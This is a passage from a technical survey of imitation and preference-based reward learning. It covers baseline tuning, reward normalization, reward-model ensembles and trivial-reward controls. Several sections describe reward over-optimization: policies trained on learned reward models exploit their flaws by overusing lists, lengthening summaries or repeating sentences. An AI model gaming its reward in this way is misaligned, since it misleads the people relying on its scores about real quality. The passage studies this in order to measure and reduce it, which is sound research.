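| PWIL | 25 | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
| AdRIL | 5 | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| AdRIL | 25 | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |
| Behavioral cloning | 5 | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
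| Behavioral cloning | 25 | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| GMMIL | 5 | 575 | 300 | 820 | 60 |
| GMMIL | 25 | −8 | 620 | 855 | 13 |

PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning) rewards the policy for staying close to the expert's recorded steps. AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning) gives the expert's steps a fixed positive reward and the policy's older steps a negative one. GAIL is now the most reliable method, and GMMIL fails almost everywhere.

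Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank tried hard to get GMMIL and the two omitted methods to work. All three had trained successfully on-policy in an early version of the code, so they attribute the later problems to the switch to off-policy learning. That is plausible, but the simulator, the demonstrations and the tuning budget also changed. Using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for every method did not make the comparison neutral, because by 2023 researchers had spent years working on off-policy training for GAIL, while no such work had helped GMMIL.

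Giving each method the same number of tuning rounds isn't neutral either. The methods had between 7 and 18 settings to tune. If each setting had only two values, 30 rounds would cover 23% of the 128 combinations for the method with the fewest settings, but only about 0.01% of the 262,144 combinations for the method with the most. An automatic search does better than these figures suggest because it uses early results to choose later trials, but the simpler method still has an advantage. However, the search ranges drew on Orsini and colleagues' sweep, so GAIL benefited from half a million training runs that didn't count toward its 30 rounds.

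Tuning also made the method names less accurate. The options for GAIL included the AIRL and FAIRL reward formulas, so the GAIL rows show the best variant the search found. For AdRIL with five demonstrations, the search chose a setting that turns off the negative reward for old steps. This turns AdRIL into an earlier method, SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), so the poor scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d are results for SQIL's reward.

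The amount of data matters as much as the choice of method. On Walker2d, GAIL beats cloning by 4,201 points with five demonstrations but by only 100 points with 25. A paper that tests only one amount can make cloning look much worse than GAIL or almost as good, depending on which amount it chose.

Cloning's scores here are also hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, whose cloned policies came close to expert performance on MuJoCo robots with one complete demonstration. In the later comparison, cloning with five complete demonstrations scored 588 on Ant and 52 on HalfCheetah. The two studies used demonstrations from different experts. The later one also gave cloning the same policy network as SAC, which outputs a distribution over actions, and Li and colleagues had found that this kind of network can harm cloning. Either difference could explain the gap, as could choosing settings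 by their worst result. Training Li and colleagues' simpler network on the same public demonstrations would help narrow down the cause. Without that test, the size of GAIL's advantage with little data remains uncertain.

### Comparisons since 2025

Recent papers control some of these factors but not others. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) gives its baselines the same policy model and PPO implementation, which removes most differences between codebases. It compares its method with T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations, rather than with the newer D-REX, because D-REX only adds a way to generate the rankings automatically. This keeps the comparison focused on the difference being studied. However, the policies run on nearly identical settings without extensive tuning, so a method that needs a different learning rate would look worse than it is.

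*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) uses an automatic search for all its tuning and runs every evaluation with the same seeds. Its demonstrations come from version 4 of the standard robot tasks, while some popular collections still use version 2. Using the newer version makes the experiments easier to reproduce with current software, but a baseline's score from an older paper belongs in the same table only if the versions match.

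*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* takes behavioral cloning, GAIL and AIRL from the imitation library and PWIL from Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's repository. For one baseline, it uses previously reported numbers on some of the data. Each method receives a single demonstration, which the repositories' default settings may not suit, since the tuned settings in the 2023 comparison changed with the number of demonstrations. A repository's name alone may not identify the implementation, because version 1.0 of Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's code contains on-policy methods and version 2.0 contains off-policy ones. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank blame this same change for GMMIL's collapse.

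## What do reward normalization and ensembles contribute in preference learning?

A short description of preference learning leaves out most of what its reference program does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games from choices between pairs of short clips. On the robot tasks, 700 choices were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Besides fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model and training a policy on it, their reference program normalizes rewards, averages several reward models and changes how episodes end. Later researchers have kept some of these steps, dropped others and occasionally reinvented them.

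### The pipeline step by step

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the environment and trains on the predicted reward. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or skips the pair. The reward model keeps training on the growing set of choices. Around this loop the team made several further decisions, and their ablations tested only some of them:

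| Choice | What the program does | Removed in an ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalization | Shifts predicted rewards to mean zero and gives them a fixed spread | No |
| Ensemble | Trains three reward models on resampled choices, normalizes each and averages them | Yes, together with query selection |
| Regularization | Adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep validation loss at 1.1 to 1.5 times training loss; adds dropout on some tasks | Weight penalty only |
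| Label noise | Assumes that 10% of answers are random | No |
| Query selection | Draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the models disagree most | Yes |
| Timing of questions | Spreads them over training at a falling rate | Yes |
| Episode endings | Removes early endings and substitutes a penalty | No |

The assumption about label noise is a small change to the formula with a large effect on the loss. If 10% of answers are coin flips, the predicted probability of a choice becomes

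$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. $P'$ never falls below 0.05, so a single answer can add at most $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Under the plain model, one careless answer about a pair with a reward gap of 10 adds 10, and training shrinks the rewards to reduce that cost.

The team removed early endings because they reveal part of the task. The imitation library calls for fixed-length episodes for the same reason. A robot that leaves its permitted range instead gets a penalty, which the policy has to learn from the choices between clips. On Atari, the program blacks out the score and hides lost lives and episode restarts from the policy. The team also dropped the usual penalty for large forces on the robots' joints, because a person watching a clip can't see them. These changes make the test fairer but also change the task, so Hopper scores from this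 paper shouldn't be compared directly with ordinary Hopper scores.

### What the ablations tested

The choices in the ablations came from the true reward. The robot experiments used 700 choices and five runs per setting, and the Atari experiments used about 5,500 choices and three runs.

Asking every question at the start of training worked poorly because the policy later reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. On the robots, comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result. The robots also did much worse when the reward model was trained to predict a clip's true total reward instead of the outcome of a comparison. On Atari, neither of these training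 targets was consistently better, probably because the program clips Atari rewards, so only their sign matters.

Choosing the pairs of clips on which the ensemble members disagreed most impaired performance on some tasks. The choice of clips also determined results in Freire and colleagues' small test environments, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets.

Christiano and colleagues' full method chooses questions using disagreement between reward models, so removing the ensemble also forced them to choose questions at random. The gap between the full method and the version without an ensemble therefore reflects both changes. Comparing the version without an ensemble to the one that keeps it but chooses questions at random gives a cleaner estimate of the ensemble's effect. They present these results as learning curves without summary numbers, and they never switch normalization off.

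### Why the zero point matters

Normalization looks like housekeeping, but it settles something that the choices leave open. Take two clips of $k$ steps each and add a constant $c$ to every reward. The difference that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big(r^1_t + c\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{k}\big(r^2_t + c\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} r^1_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} r^2_t$$

The constant cancels, so the loss is the same for every value of $c$. If the clips had different lengths $k_1$ and $k_2$, a term $c\,(k_1-k_2)$ would remain and the data would provide some information about $c$.

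Whole episodes often have different lengths. Suppose one policy survives for 100 steps at a reward of 0.2 per step, while another finishes in 30 steps at 0.5 per step. Without discounting, their returns are 20 and 15. If we subtract 0.4 from every reward, the returns become −20 and 3. Both reward models fit the choices equally well, but they rank the two policies in opposite orders. Subtracting more than $5/70 \approx 0.07$ per step is enough to reverse the ranking.

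Shifting the mean reward to zero fixes the value of $c$, which affects what the policy learns when episodes can end early. The reward after an episode ends is usually treated as zero, so each step after the end counts as much as an average step. A policy that is currently doing worse than average then gains by ending the episode. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings, so the choice was harmless for them, but the same normalization causes this problem in environments where an episode ends when the robot falls over.

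In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) worked offline. They trained a reward model on a few hundred choices, used it to label a fixed set of recorded behavior, and then trained a policy on those recordings without acting in the environment. On Hopper and Walker2d, they replaced the reward model's negative outputs with zero. Without some such step, performance fell severely on some of the MuJoCo tasks. They suspect that negative rewards caused termination bias, and they acknowledge that forcing rewards to be nonnegative makes an assumption that may not hold for the true reward.

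Gao and colleagues' results table shows how much a baseline's score can differ between implementations. On one Hopper dataset, the plain Bradley–Terry reward model had a published score of 11.6, while their reimplementation scored 64.3 and the new method scored 83.0. Averaged over the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the scores were 62.4, 77.7 and 90.0, so the new method leads the published baseline by 27.6 points and the reimplementation by 12.3. On one of the two Walker2d datasets, the reimplemented baseline beats the new method, 69.5 to 64.1. Gao and colleagues explain that they report both baseline scores because choices such as reward normalization can have a significant effect. They did not separate the effect of normalization from that of other implementation differences.

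### Why the scale matters

The spread of the rewards is a second free choice. Multiply every reward by a positive number $a$ in the usual objective for language models:

$$\mathbb{E}[a\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty. The same is true of halving an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

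Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. They used an entropy bonus of 0.01 on Atari and on nearly all the robot tasks, so the bonus was 20 times stronger relative to the reward on Atari. The smaller reward scale let them keep the settings that worked with the games' true rewards, and they mention that changing the learning rates and the entropy bonus would have had the same effect.

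The scale of reward scores can confound a comparison. Two reward models can rank every response identically and still produce different policies at the same $\beta$ if one spreads its scores twice as far. Readers of a results table would attribute the difference to reward model quality, even though adjusting $\beta$ for one model would have removed it.

Label noise also changes the reward scale. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting reward gap for a pair is $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$, whereas with perfectly consistent labels the gap can keep growing throughout training. The same KL weight then constrains the policy more in the noisy experiment, unless the code rescales the rewards first.

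Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured what normalization contributes in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward models gave nearly the same reward to very different steps, which leaves a policy little to learn from. Normalizing the average of the models' rewards enlarged both the differences and the errors. They got better results by normalizing each model's rewards separately and then averaging, which they call ensemble normalization. The 2017 program also normalizes before averaging.

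Without normalization, their method's average over nine MuJoCo datasets fell from 82.88 to 80.30 (standard deviations 1.20 and 0.77 over five seeds). The drop is modest but large compared with the gaps between methods. The next-best method in their table averages 78.32, so the lead is 4.56 points with normalization and 1.98 without it. The 4.56-point lead supports the method's central idea only if the runner-up's rewards were also normalized.

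Normalizing the *true* rewards lowered the score significantly. Tu and colleagues think this distorts rewards that were already exact. A paper that normalizes all rewards for consistency could therefore lower the score of the baseline trained on the true reward, making the learned reward look closer to the ideal than it is.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Since 2023, most interest in ensembles has come from work on language models, where they are meant to prevent over-optimization. A reward model only approximates what people want. As a policy trains on it, the real quality of its responses rises and then falls, even though the predicted reward keeps rising, because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates. If several reward models overrate different responses, their combined score should be harder to exploit.

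With members $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the usual combinations are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{spread}} = \bar r - \lambda\, s$$

where $s$ measures how much the members disagree and $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the variance for $s$, while Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use the standard deviation. The two penalties respond differently to scale. Doubling all rewards doubles the standard deviation along with the mean, but it quadruples the variance, so a value of $\lambda$ tuned for the variance penalty is right only at one reward scale.

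With the mean, one member that greatly overrates a bad response can give it a high ensemble score. The minimum avoids this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, though it can be too cautious. Both the minimum and the spread penalty also assume that the members' scores are comparable, but under the Bradley–Terry model each member's scores can be shifted by a different constant for every prompt.

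An invented example shows what can go wrong. Three ensemble members score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Member 1 gives A 3.0 and B 1.0, member 2 gives them 1.8 and 1.2, and member 3, which penalizes A for a flaw, gives them −1.0 and 0.9. Subtracting 5 from both of member 1's scores does not change the difference between them, so its preference between A and B stays the same.

| Rule | A, before | B, before | Winner | A, after | B, after | Winner |
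|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.27 | 1.03 | A | −0.40 | −0.63 | A |
| Minimum | −1.0 | 0.9 | B | −2.0 | −4.0 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.14 | 1.03 | B | −1.69 | −3.47 | A |

Before the shift, the two cautious rules, the minimum and the spread penalty, reject A because of member 3's scores. After the shift, the minimum equals member 1's scores, which are now the lowest, and the spread penalty penalizes disagreement that comes only from the offsets. Offsets don't change the mean's ranking, but a member with a larger scale still has more influence on it, which is a good reason to normalize each member before averaging.

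Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the offsets during training by adding a small penalty, $0.01\,(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the two scores for each prompt toward a sum of zero. Coste and colleagues describe no such step. The members of their ensembles share a pretrained model and training data, which may keep the offsets small, but this doesn't apply to a program that downloads five unrelated reward models and takes the minimum of their scores.

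### The case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues used an artificial setup, following earlier work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied all the preferences in place of a human. Much smaller reward models learned from those preferences, and the gold model then graded the resulting policy, so the team could measure over-optimization without hiring human raters. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter open Pythia model, and the learned reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

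Each ensemble consisted of five reward models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. The team used each ensemble in two ways: best-of-n sampling and 3,000 steps of PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects one, with no further training. The resulting KL distance from the original policy is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 8.4 at the largest value they used, $n = 12{,}500$.

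With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels (up to 70% according to the abstract). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but the mean still did with noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty, with weight 0.01, to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

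These percentages overstate the improvement. The gold score comes from a reward model, so its zero is arbitrary. If the gold model added 10 to every score, a rise from 1 to 1.75 (75%) would become a rise from 11 to 11.75 (about 7%). The win rates in the appendix don't have this problem. In the same noisy best-of-n experiment, the ensembles' responses beat the single models' about 58% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. For the largest reward models, the win rates were 72% to 74%.

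The single-model baseline is the average of the five ensemble members, each used alone. That seems fair, because the members differed in how badly they over-optimized and nobody could have picked the good ones in advance. The member with the highest validation loss held up well, while others with lower losses did not. A paper that compares one reward model with one ensemble could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on the seed. The team ran most of the additional PPO experiments with only one PPO seed, citing the low variance it had seen.

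### The case for caution

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and a wider range of reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned every copy five times on each task. They could then compare *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members start from the same pretrained model, with *pretrain ensembles*, whose members start from different ones.

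The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. On TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked the same one highest only 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they did not. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor predictor of which response a reward model will rank highest among many.

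Pretrain ensembles did best. With best-of-64 sampling on TL;DR and the largest models, a single reward model beat the SFT policy on 85.3% of prompts, as judged by a larger T5 model. A fine-tune ensemble reached 87.3% and a pretrain ensemble 90.0%, both averaging their members' rewards. The differences between rules for combining rewards were small, and the mean was usually at or near the top, which is some evidence against the view that ensembles work by estimating rewards conservatively.

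In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's advantage depended heavily on the KL weight. These are scores from the larger T5 model on Helpfulness, a chat-assistant task, with reward models of 220 million parameters:

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

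The pretrain ensemble leads the single model by 1.57 at a penalty weight of 0.025, but by only 0.04 at 0.3. When each method uses its best weight, the pretrain ensemble leads by 0.32, and the fine-tune ensemble, which is the practical option for most people, leads by only 0.07. A paper that tests only one weak penalty will therefore mostly measure how much the single model would have gained from a stronger penalty.

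The policies also learned patterns that the ensembles did not prevent, because all the ensemble members scored these patterns highly. On Helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's responses were lists. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

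### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers find that ensembles help, but they disagree about how much over-optimization remains. Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate it, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it in many fine-tune ensembles and some pretrain ensembles. Several differences between the studies could explain this, and no experiment separates them. Coste's team used synthetic preferences and tracked scores over a fixed number of PPO steps. Eisenstein's team used human preferences and trained roughly to convergence at each KL weight, which gives a policy more time to exploit flaws in the reward model.

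The choice of ground truth probably matters as well. In the synthetic setup, the gold model is right by definition. If it scores lists highly, writing more lists counts as an improvement, and no score can reveal it as a flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they added a second judge, a large language model that had not trained on the preference data. It detected more over-optimization than the T5 judge, which had trained on the same preferences as the reward models. One of the few responses printed in Coste's appendix, from a policy trained with the variance penalty, explains cloud computing by repeating in five consecutive sentences that users can access their data quickly. This is only one example, but a gold score can miss this kind of flaw.

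Shared errors also limit what any number of members can do. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

At $\rho = 0.2$, an ensemble of five members cuts the variance to 36% of its original value. At $\rho = 0.8$, five members cut it only to 84%, and twenty to 81%. Separate pretraining helps by lowering $\rho$. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected in 2022 that shared pretraining caused their own negative results with reward ensembles.

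Research in 2026 still treats the problem as open. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies ensembles through the covariance of their evaluators. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) seeks robustness in the sign of the advantage, which determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely. That paper and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) both cite the two ensemble studies.

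### Ensembles outside language models

Gao and colleagues tested an ensemble for a different reason, to check whether averaging alone could explain their method's advantage. Their method scores each action in light of what happened next and averages over 20 possible futures. For comparison, they gave the plain reward model an ensemble of 5 and then 20 members that differed only in their initial weights, and averaged the scores. This baseline still trailed the new method, and they conclude that simple ensembling does not help decide which action deserves the credit.

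More papers should include a control like this one. Its result doesn't contradict the language model results. The ensemble used only the mean of its members' predictions, with no penalty for disagreement. The policy also trained on fixed recordings, which gave it fewer chances to find whatever the reward model overrates. If every member misassigns credit in the same way, the formula above implies that going from 5 members to 20 would hardly matter.

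In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) train a quadrotor to fly repeated vertical loops and reward disagreement among the reward models, which Coste's team penalizes. At each step, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the disagreement, then adds its absolute value to the mean reward. On average, this adds $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times the disagreement, so the policy in effect trains on the mean reward plus that amount.

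It can make sense either to penalize or to reward ensemble disagreement. In the language model experiments the reward model is frozen, so a response it overrates stays overrated, and the policy should avoid uncertain regions. The quadrotor's reward models keep receiving new preferences during training, so if the policy flies somewhere they disagree about, the next round of preference queries can resolve the disagreement. A paper that compares ensembles with single models needs to state whether the reward model is frozen or still being updated, because the same penalty could help in the first case and stop the policy from exploring in the second.

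The evidence for the bonus itself is mixed. The team added their three components one at a time, with three seeds and 1,000 synthetic preferences. These are the best evaluation scores during training:

| Version | Simulated walker | Quadrotor loops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference learning with PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| + loss that accounts for uncertainty | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| + bonus for disagreement | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
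| + resetting the worst reward model | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

Merk and colleagues count the bonus among the largest gains on both tasks. On the quadrotor, however, the average score fell by 127 points when they added the bonus and rose by 229 when they added the resets. The bonus may work only with the resets, since a single bad reward model can create disagreement everywhere. It is equally possible that the bonus only lowered the score and the resets produced the whole improvement. A run with resets and no bonus would distinguish these explanations, but it would take more than three seeds because the spreads are so wide.

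### Were the comparisons made at equal compute?

An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one of its members, and that compute could go to a larger reward model instead. Coste and colleagues did not compare the two options. They argue that fine-tuning extra copies takes little compute compared with pretraining a bigger model, and they show that ensembles still help at each of their three model sizes. The first point holds for someone who has to do the pretraining, but larger pretrained models are often free to download. The Pythia family itself has models between the 44 million and 1.3 billion parameter sizes they used, and one of these could have served as a single-model baseline.

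Eisenstein and colleagues don't make the comparison either, but their appendix has the numbers for a rough version of it. Five models of 770 million parameters add up to 3.85 billion, somewhat more than their single model of 3 billion. Five of 220 million add up to 1.1 billion, against a single model of 770 million. The win rates below are for best-of-n sampling, using the mean for the ensembles:

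| Reward model | Total parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220M, fine-tune ensemble | 1.1B | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Five of 220M, pretrain ensemble | 1.1B | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One of 770M | 0.77B | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five of 770M, fine-tune ensemble | 3.85B | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Five of 770M, pretrain ensemble | 3.85B | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One of 3B | 3B | 85.3% | 77.9% |

At the smaller scale, a single bigger model beats both ensembles on TL;DR and Helpfulness with fewer parameters. At the larger scale, the pretrain ensemble matches the single model on TL;DR and does slightly better on Helpfulness. The fine-tune ensembles trail the single model in all four comparisons, though in one the gap is only 0.3 points.

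Pretrain ensembles do somewhat better under reinforcement learning. With the best KL weight for each, a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models scored 2.04 on TL;DR and 2.29 on Helpfulness, while the single 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.73 and 2.32. The fine-tune ensembles scored 1.66 and 2.20, below the single model on both tasks. Parameter counts only approximate compute, and the judge was trained on the same preferences as the models it judged. Still, these results give little reason to prefer a fine-tune ensemble when a larger pretrained model is available.

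*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network, which takes hardly more compute than a single reward model. In a synthetic setup with three seeds, this version over-optimized less than ordinary PPO at nearly equal compute. The paper also includes a full ensemble of three, and it justifies that size by citing earlier work by Coste's team as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth member. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three members and four, so the full ensemble in that comparison is probably weaker than the one they would recommend.

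## Does a high benchmark score show that a good reward was learned?

Papers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring that policy's return under the true reward, which the benchmark's designers know. A high score is evidence for the learned reward only if a bad reward would have scored lower, which is often not the case. In online training, a policy trained on a constant reward reached a third of the expert's score on Hopper. In similar checks on recorded datasets and on language models, rewards that contain no information about the task have produced even better results.

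### Datasets that need no reward

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted to test rewards learned from preferences in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy trains only on recorded behavior. They first checked whether training on the popular D4RL datasets requires a reward at all. They replaced every recorded reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and otherwise trained policies as usual. A dataset's name identifies the robot and the skill level of the policy that produced the recordings.

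| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

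The algorithm behind these numbers, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), makes the result less mysterious. It imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{data}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\; e^{(R_{s,a} - V(s))/\beta}\right]$$

Here $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the estimated return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, every weight is $e^0 = 1$ and the formula becomes behavioral cloning, so the 963.6 on Hopper-medium is a behavioral cloning score. With a constant positive reward, the return depends only on how long the episode continued, so actions followed by more steps get more weight. On Hopper those are the actions that kept the robot upright, which probably explains why training with the average reward scored higher than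 training with zero reward.

Maze2D is different because its recordings show a ball traveling to random places, but in the test the ball must reach one particular goal. The recorded actions don't identify that goal, so a policy that only imitates them does worse than one that acts at random.

Shin and colleagues turn these scores into a percentage. Let $G$ be the score with the true reward, and let $A$, $Z$ and $N$ be the scores with the average reward, with zero reward, and for a random policy:

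$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A,Z,N),\; 0\big)}{G - \min(A,Z,N)} \times 100\%$$

For Maze2D-medium this is $(134.6 - 44.8)/(134.6 - 30.5)$, or 86%. The team set a threshold of 20% and ran its main experiments on the five datasets it judged to pass.

In their later results, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. On Hopper-medium, the best learned reward scored 93.6, but the average reward scores about 104, so the high score does not show that the method nearly recovered the true reward from a small number of comparisons. On Maze2D-medium, the best learned reward scored 86.4 and both trivial rewards score below zero, so the learned reward must have accounted for nearly all of the performance there.

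The study averages each score over only three seeds, and its published table covers only AWR, although the team tried four offline algorithms. The scores on expert data are also suspiciously low. AWR scored 467.8 with HalfCheetah's expert recordings and 4,096 with the mediocre ones, while GAIL passed 11,000 on the same robot in Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's comparison. A degradation of 0% on HalfCheetah-expert therefore means that the true reward and the trivial ones all failed, so it isn't evidence that a trivial reward is good enough. At least one percentage also doesn't match the formula. On a kitchen dataset, training on the average reward scored 0.5 and training on the true reward scored 0.3, but the table gives a degradation of 16.7% instead of zero.

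### The survival instinct

With zero reward, AWR can only copy the behavior in its dataset. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found offline algorithms that did better than copying, even with wrong rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on D4RL datasets and on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with ten seeds per setting. They used the true reward and three wrong ones: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward multiplied by −1. On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards beat behavioral cloning, and in a few cases also beat policies trained on the true reward.

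The explanation lies in a precaution that most offline algorithms take. A policy that learns from recordings cannot find out what happens after an action nobody recorded, so the algorithm assumes the worst about such actions. The literature calls this pessimism. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, whatever reward $\tilde r$ it receives:

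$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

$V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's expected return under $\tilde r$. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint requires the policy never to leave the data. The team calls this tendency to stay inside the data a survival instinct. If $\tilde r$ is zero, every policy that stays inside the data is equally good, and the score depends entirely on what the data permit.

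In many datasets, a policy can stay within the data for long only by doing the task well. Hopper's recordings, for example, stop when the robot falls. A policy trained to remain among recorded states for a thousand steps has to keep hopping, and it will do so even if its reward is the negative of the true one. Cloning doesn't plan ahead in this way because it copies each action without accounting for whether the recordings run out ten steps later.

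The exceptions are consistent with this explanation. The "medium-replay" datasets for Hopper and Walker2d mix recordings from many policies, so they contain several ways of surviving, some good and some bad. On these datasets, the wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so length carries no information, and wrong rewards at best roughly matched cloning in most cases. The results also depended on the algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, performed well with wrong rewards, while the popular CQL failed almost completely with them on Walker2d.

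For Hopper and Walker2d, the team deleted the final step of each fall from the data before training on wrong rewards. This makes falling look like something outside the data, which a pessimistic algorithm avoids. The main runs with the true reward used the original datasets, which complicates the comparison because the two sets of runs differed in more than the reward. An appendix also tests the deletion with the true reward.

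Li and colleagues recommend that papers on offline algorithms also report results with wrong rewards, and they propose a score for how much a dataset helps:

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\; 0\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and each $J$ is the true return of a policy trained on one of the wrong rewards. If the best return is 100, the score is 10 when the worst of the three policies gets 90 and 1.25 when it gets 20. With ATAC, the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d scored infinity.

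This score uses the *worst* of the wrong rewards, whereas the degradation formula compares the true reward with the *best* trivial baseline. The best baseline is the more useful comparison for reward learning, because a constant reward can do as well as any reward learned from people even on a dataset where the negated reward fails badly.

### Random rewards in language models

In 2025 a similar problem appeared in language models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to learn a reward. But several groups had proposed replacements for the answer key, such as the model's own most common answer, and many of them tested their proposals mainly on Qwen2.5, a family of open models strong in mathematics.

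Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column below shows each reward's gain minus the gain from a coin-flip reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points | Lead over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 7.7 |
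| The most common of 64 answers | 27.1 | 5.7 |
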